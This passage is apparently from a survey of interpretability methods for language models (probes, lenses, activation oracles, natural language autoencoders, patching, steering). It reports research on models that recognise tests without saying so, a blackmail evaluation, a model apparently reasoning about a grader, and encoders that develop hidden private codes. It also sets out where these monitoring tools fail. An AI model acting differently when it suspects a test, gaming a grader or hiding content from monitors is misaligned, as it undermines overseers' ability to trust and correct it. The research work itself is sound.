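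Both sets of measurements can be right. The dispute is partly about whether "sparse" refers to a share of neurons or an absolute number, and the number matters more to a developer. If 3 per cent of 286,000 neurons could not be interpreted, each token would involve more than 8,000 of them. The group hasn't yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main function, but plans to do so with a labelling study.

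Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets neurons by what they add to the residual stream rather than by what makes them fire. In one example, a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active in prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts usually depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

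Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. Cammarata counted the jobs of each pole, while Shone and Dunlap counted cases in which two unrelated contributions coincide. The John neuron passes their test, but a developer who used it to detect conversations about hacking would also flag conversations about Bible study. Knowing what a neuron adds helps a lot in working out how the model reaches an answer, but it helps less in recognising what a conversation is about.

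### What changes for developers

Neurons are now a sensible place to start. A developer can inspect them in any version of a model, including those saved during training, without training an autoencoder for each one. Inspecting neurons directly also avoids the information lost when an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team is therefore usually better off training a classifier if it has labelled examples of the fault it is looking for, and using neurons if it has none.

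A neuron's dashboard entry should contain more than one label. It should list what makes the neuron fire at several strengths, separately for positive and negative activations, and what the neuron adds in each case. For autoencoder features, developers should run the same labelling procedure on a copy of the network with random weights and treat a score as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the copy's score.

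Better labels still depend on which inputs somebody chose to examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label drawn from ordinary text is least reliable in those situations. If a neuron has a second role that appears only after a rare trigger phrase, and the examined inputs don't include that phrase, the display will show only the first role.

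A complete inventory of a model's parts is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work starts from a particular incident, so the developer can search only the activations recorded during it and compare them with those from similar runs in which the model behaved well.

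## Translating activations into words

A developer investigating a strange reply wants to know what the model was representing at particular points in that conversation. Labels for neurons and features help only if somebody has already labelled the right ones. A readout instead translates the activation itself into a score, a list of words or a few sentences. Readouts that produce sentences can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they can also be wrong in more ways than the other kinds.

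### Linear probes

The simplest readout is a linear probe, which developers train to detect a single property. Like a neuron, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, here the numbers in the activation h. It then adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

With weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −1 and an activation of (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the probability is 98 per cent.

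Training a probe requires labelled examples. For evaluation awareness, a developer can record activations for prompts that state the situation outright, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The developer can then use the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as w. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested several probes of this type in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

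A probe needs so little computation that a developer can run it on every token. But it checks for only one property, which somebody has to choose in advance, and it may detect something that merely accompanies that property. A probe built from those two prompts might respond to the word "evaluator" and fail on a test that doesn't contain that word.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens needs no labels because it uses the model's own vocabulary. To score the tokens after the last layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a table of numbers, W_U, which has one row for each token. The logit lens applies the same step early, to the stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

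logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. This works fairly well in late layers, where the stream is already close to its final form. Earlier layers may represent the same content in different directions, and the resulting list of tokens is often meaningless.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a correction for this problem, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A Jacobian is a table that shows how a small change in each number of one list affects each number of another. For each layer, the researchers calculated

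J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves the stream unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Averaging across prompts reduces effects specific to how one prompt uses a concept and keeps the general tendency to say the word. Suppose strengthening an activation that represents France raises the score for "France" by 1 in each of four prompts. One prompt asks for the country's capital, and there the same change also raises the score for "Paris" by 2. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would rank "Paris" first. Averaged over all four prompts, the effect is 1 for "France" and 0.5 for "Paris", so the lens shows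 the intermediate step rather than the answer. The tuned lens, an older method, uses a table trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training makes it tend to skip ahead to the answer.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, then "nine", and later "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output.

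The lens can only produce single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may show up only through related words. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise. The few lens words that stand out at any moment account for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, so they miss most of what the model represents.

### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

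An activation oracle is a language model that developers fine-tune to answer questions about another model's activations. A developer inserts an activation and asks, for example, what language the text that produced it is in. Training requires examples with known answers. Anthropic describes two kinds: yes/no questions about a text's properties, and questions about the words that come before or after the token where the activation was recorded. According to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2026), activation oracles can recover facts that a model learned during fine-tuning and that don't appear in its input.

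A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, and *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes an independent version. Its first half, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a short description z. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

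L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the rebuilt ones at 0.15 from the originals, the score is 0.7.

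The training works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text fragments, with an eye to what a model would need in order to predict the next word. Both halves practise on pairs of activations and summaries, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The program draws a batch of new activations, and the verbaliser writes descriptions of them.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activations, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the error.
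4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors. A penalty keeps its style close to what it learned in step 1.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. The autoencoders in the study reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

L does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended up producing gibberish while the score rose. The readability therefore comes from step 1 and the penalty, and some of the content may come from them too.

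The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by choosing positions based on their place in the structure of the chat, such as the markers between turns. Success meant producing at least one description of the threat. On three of four datasets, describing 5 per cent of positions kept about 96 per cent of the success rate of describing them all.

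### Why an early Claude replied in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on these conversations. For a prompt that had produced a Russian reply, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

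They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. A verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

The model seemed to repeatedly infer a "real" native language behind the English text, which suggested that someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English for the fine-tuning data but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the original language from faint clues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

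This discovery is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for the exact wording of the descriptions. The same faulty data could produce a model that represents "the user is Russian" or "the reply will be in Russian". The difference hardly matters for debugging, because either description would lead a developer to check the languages in the training data.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

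Training data can't establish whether a model suspects it is being tested, and the model's own words may not reveal it either. In a UK AI Security Institute comparison cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time when asked after an interaction, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

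Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbaliser to look for awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and generated a description for each. A grading model then checked whether the descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. If at least one did, the conversation was counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent of them. A separate grader looked for awareness in the model's own text.

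Since nobody can observe what a model believes, the researchers made three changes that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the measurement followed.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. Among 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the method flagged two for awareness of being tested, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as the approximate noise level. Measured awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced awareness more than 5 per cent of the time on only one evaluation, in which it has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer.

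Next, the researchers changed the activations. They took the difference between the activations for a prompt that mentions testing and those for a matched prompt that doesn't, and added it at every layer. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the difference instead.

Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

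The measurement can therefore help compare evaluations, but it isn't calibrated. The rate depends on the number of tokens sampled, because a single flagged description is enough for a conversation to count as aware. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would make 4.9 per cent of conversations count as aware with 50 tokens and 18 per cent with 200. A rate of 20 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time. The noise level is also uncertain, since two flags in 50 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5 and 14 per cent.

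The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected less than the model expressed in words. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, question whether the study measured a belief. They accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but a state that represents artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes in the same way. One of the study's own examples supports this objection, because the grader counted a description that mentioned the "swebench task format", named after a well-known programming benchmark, as evidence of awareness. A model could recognise that format without concluding that it was being tested. The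 experiment with altered activations also has a weakness, because it adds test-related content to the activations that the verbaliser reads and so mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect such content.

To get a label for evaluation awareness, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on invented documents about a family of models that print the sign § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its replies. When the researchers told the model that it was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in less than 1 per cent of replies on every dataset where they tried this.

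They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations and scored each readout by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random reply with the sign a higher score than a random reply without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The readouts worked best just before the model began its reasoning. At that point, the median AUC across four datasets was 0.66 for the best of ten probes, 0.72 for the best of 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, and 0.63 for the best activation oracle. These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because each is the best of several attempts. On one of the datasets, all three methods had AUCs close to 0.5.

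The study did not test natural language autoencoders, and its label is imperfect. The model printed the sign for 99.7 per cent of questions from a general-knowledge exam but only 5 per cent of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. The sign seems to indicate that a prompt looks like an exam question, so if a readout detected a subtler suspicion, the study would not count it as a success. Still, the readouts did poorly even on such conspicuous cues, which is a reason to distrust a probe or lens that detects no awareness in an ordinary model.

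### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

A description can contain false claims even when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about the input text, since anyone can check these, and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones.

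Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for testing individual claims. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check important findings by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld explain that the reconstruction score can't show whether a description is correct, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may already be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim is true.

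Šekrst and Geld's argument about the score is convincing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof either. The dispute is over what to do next. Šekrst and Geld point out that checking by other methods is easy for ordinary bugs but hardest for hidden goals or a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which are the main reasons for building the tool. They want developers to report what identifies an activation separately from what explains it, and to mark every explanation as a hypothesis until somebody has changed the activation and observed the predicted effect. They also want developers to publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing. That seems reasonable, though the error rate for claims about processing could be lower.

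Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to measure how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction became noticeably worse. It did for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The score therefore reflects a text's general subject much more than its details.

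The 2 per cent is a lower bound because the test often misses content that is present. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected that topic only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed other claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5 per cent, which is still low.

In small artificial settings where the true content was known exactly, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser consistently wrote something false and the reconstructor relied on it. This happened in all five runs with standard training. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the false wording when it read the same descriptions.

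Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the autoencoders probably don't rely on exact phrasing. But this check could miss a code of the type Dingeto found. If "red mirror" stands for something else, the French for "red mirror" might carry the same hidden meaning.

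Two remedies have had some success. Dingeto trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a linear probe to detect. On a small language model, an independent probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. However, a developer has to choose the facts in advance, which loses the main advantage of free descriptions.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, kept the descriptions free-form and rewarded true claims about the text during a short final phase of training. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward can't be applied to claims about the model's processing, because the judge has nothing to check them against.

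Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. A developer who picks the version with the highest reconstruction score may therefore not get the most informative descriptions.

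### Does the readout only repeat nearby text?

A readout might be accurate only because it recovers words near the activation, which the developer could read directly. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026). *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the same oracles, explains that they are prone to text inversion because about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples ask for words before or after a position. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that recovering the input text from activations and answering from that text worked about as well as verbalisation on some tasks.

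In a direct test described in the post, researchers gave a model logic puzzles, some complete and some missing a necessary fact, and forced it to write the same neutral phrase in both cases. If the oracle used more than the nearby words, its answers should have differed between the two. But in 53 of 54 cases it gave the same verdict on whether information was missing for the complete and incomplete puzzles. It also reported missing information for 59 per cent of the complete puzzles. The activations at the neutral phrase may contain no trace of the missing fact, so the result doesn't prove that the oracle failed to use available information.

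Other tests had similar results. The oracle had an AUC of only 0.60 when detecting whether a user's stated preference had swayed an answer. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers measured it on its own training examples, which inflates the score. Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong, and some had nothing to do with the problem. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it answered that the model was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

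The wording of the question also matters. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), researchers recorded activations when a model was recommending a walk over a drive. The oracle identified the recommendation in 2 of 16 cases when they asked what answer the model would give, in 7 when they asked what it was recommending, and in 11 when they asked whether it would say walk or drive. The last result is less impressive than it looks, because choosing between the two words at random would average 8. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues improved the training to address vague and invented answers. They describe the resulting oracles as much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

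The text-inversion objection is weaker for natural language autoencoders. Torrielli and colleagues used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had previously been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words. At positions where the text was identical, the verbaliser named the copy's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same. The verbaliser had also never been trained on the altered copies.

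A secret word is an easy target, though, because the fine-tuning may leave a strong trace of it throughout every conversation. A suspicion that arises once and affects a single decision could be much harder to read.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions revealed information that the model could not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either, so a developer with access to a stronger model should try giving it the transcript first.

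### Readouts as a source of hypotheses

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the Jacobian lens at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and give many false positives. Many concepts don't correspond to a single token, and averaging over ordinary text gives only a rough direction for those that do. Nanda's team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but its tests with poetry and arithmetic failed.

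The lens's value to an investigator is clearest in an example involving suspicious search results. The lens words suggested that the model had recognised a prompt injection (text planted to override its instructions), an explanation Nanda had not thought of on first reading the case. The lens is also fairly easy to try, because an average over ten prompts works almost as well as one over 1,000.

Nanda is less sure about evaluation awareness, and would become only moderately more confident that a model suspected a test if the lens suggested it. To illustrate a moderate change, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model suspects a test, and that test-related words appear in the lens in 60 per cent of conversations where the model suspects one and 20 per cent of those where it doesn't. The chance rises to 43 per cent if the words appear and falls to 11 per cent if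 they don't.

Anthropic already uses verbalisers to look for leads in pre-release audits. According to Bazzani and Mossing, verbalisers revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

Readouts are weakest on the usual follow-up question of whether a change to the prompt would have changed what the model did. A developer who needs to know has to make the change and run the model again. Bazzani and Mossing tested readouts on this with multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked the right answer thirty times and then marked a wrong one. They asked a judge to decide from the verbaliser's description whether the symbol had caused the model's mistake. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also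 cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several readouts, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

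## Testing whether the model uses what a display shows

A readout can correctly show what an activation contains and still mislead a developer, because the model may not use that content. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and then did one of several tasks. The Jacobian lens listed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through.

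The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model named the language as French, and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into it. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern. The edit covered only the token positions of the question, so the model may have relied on the unedited activations at the passage to continue it and to notice the French sentence.

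### Ablation, patching and steering

The swap is an intervention, a change made to an activation during a run to see whether it affects the output. The input and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

**Ablation** removes the information in an activation. A developer can replace the activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on an unrelated input. Suppose a ruler neuron has an activation of 4 on a photograph, and half of that activation is added to the cancer score, bringing it to 1.5. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the diagnosis from cancerous to benign. If the neuron's average activation is 0.4, replacing the activation with that average lowers the score to −0.3 instead.

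**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate a version called causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The program saves the activations.
2. In the altered run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the input. The probability falls to 0.001.
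3. In the patched run, the program repeats the altered run but overwrites the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual.
4. The program calculates how much of the lost probability the copy restored:

share restored = (p_patched − p_altered) ÷ (p_clean − p_altered)

If the patched run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.462, the share is 0.461 ÷ 0.922, or one half. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the model carries the information needed for the answer. Hase and colleagues copied five neighbouring layers at a time, so their map locates this information only to within a few layers.

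**Steering** adds a direction v to an activation h, with a strength α:

h → h + αv

The direction often comes from the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test a description from their natural language autoencoder. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second line.

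The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ. They then changed the model's activation at the line break, in a single layer:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, for example, the added piece is half as long as the original activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked in about half the attempts. Some successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve it.

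The edit changed a word several tokens later, which is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the ending. It is weaker evidence that the model planned as usual with a new target. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit may have forced the model to output a word even though it broke the rhyme.

### Swapping a step in the reasoning

The lens experiments include a more demanding test, using questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

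c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The two columns of V are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ is the matrix that computes the amount of each in an activation. The vector c holds the two amounts, and c_swapped holds them in reverse order. If the directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn an activation of (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7). Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model changed its answer from 8 to 6.

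The test used 50 two-step factual questions and randomly chosen replacements from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top output in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and if so, the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

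They also made the same swap, from France to China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time, which a simple push towards the word "Beijing" could not have achieved. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. Swaps of number words did badly, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept.

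A further experiment suggests that most of what a probe detects has little effect on the model's answer. For each intermediate concept, the researchers built a direction from average activations, much as one builds a probe, and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

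### Unnaturally large edits

An intervention may also change the output by giving an activation a value it never has in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods do this, and noted that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation, but it can also trigger computation that never happens on ordinary inputs.

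*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the size of steering edits with natural differences between runs. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained worked examples with either correct or shuffled answers. The researchers tried to restore the right output on the shuffled prompts by steering. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the prompt with correct answers at the chosen layer and every later one.

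Steering achieved 54 per cent of the reference effect in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. But the steering vectors were 77 times as large as the typical difference between the two runs at that layer in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. At the size of that typical difference, steering did very little. Copying the correct activation at that one layer achieved less than 2 per cent of the reference effect. The experiment shows that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state in which the model normally produces it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers had picked settings where steering worked well.

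The same paper describes an edit that the model does use in its computation. The researchers trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of a written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. Developers can use the same design by making one edit, varying what the model has to do next, and checking that each output is right for the edited value. The swap from France to China is a test of this kind.

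### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even a modest-looking patch can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher takes a run with x = 1 and patches in the value from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because patching along this direction turns the first unit's variation between runs into a nonzero value in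 the second unit. Patching the third unit would also give 5, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model normally prefers "Mary" as the next word. The researchers copied in activations from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, which should make the model choose "John" if it uses those activations to pick the name. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent, the average preference is zero.

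| What they patched | Neurons in one middle layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches worked. In the middle layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

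Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as a fact about how networks represent information across many neurons. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. For example, they applied the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they removed the part of that unit's direction that has no effect on the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5.

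That calculation depends on how the remaining part is scaled. If we rescale it to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the misleading direction. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test is sound.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the 46.7 per cent patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a behaviour, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer. For a developer, the result of patching the whole layer matters more than whether "illusion" is the right word. If that doesn't weaken the right answer, the layer is a poor place to monitor or repair this behaviour, even if some direction within it can control the output.

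In an ordinary model, researchers don't know which successful patches depend on a dormant pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. When a planted pathway made individual neurons behave unusually, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of distributed alignment search on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on that pathway.

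Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did not identify these misleading edits. On the same task, two common distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than other edits were. This limits what developers can expect from methods that keep edits in the natural range, such as the one in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which moves activations along the curved region where natural ones lie instead of in a straight line.

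Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the model while holding every neuron in later layers within its usual range for that answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It did well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, with AUCs of 0.82 to 1. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

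In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, so this form of the problem seems to be rare there. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. The detector could also have missed pathways that work through unusual combinations.

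### When later layers compensate

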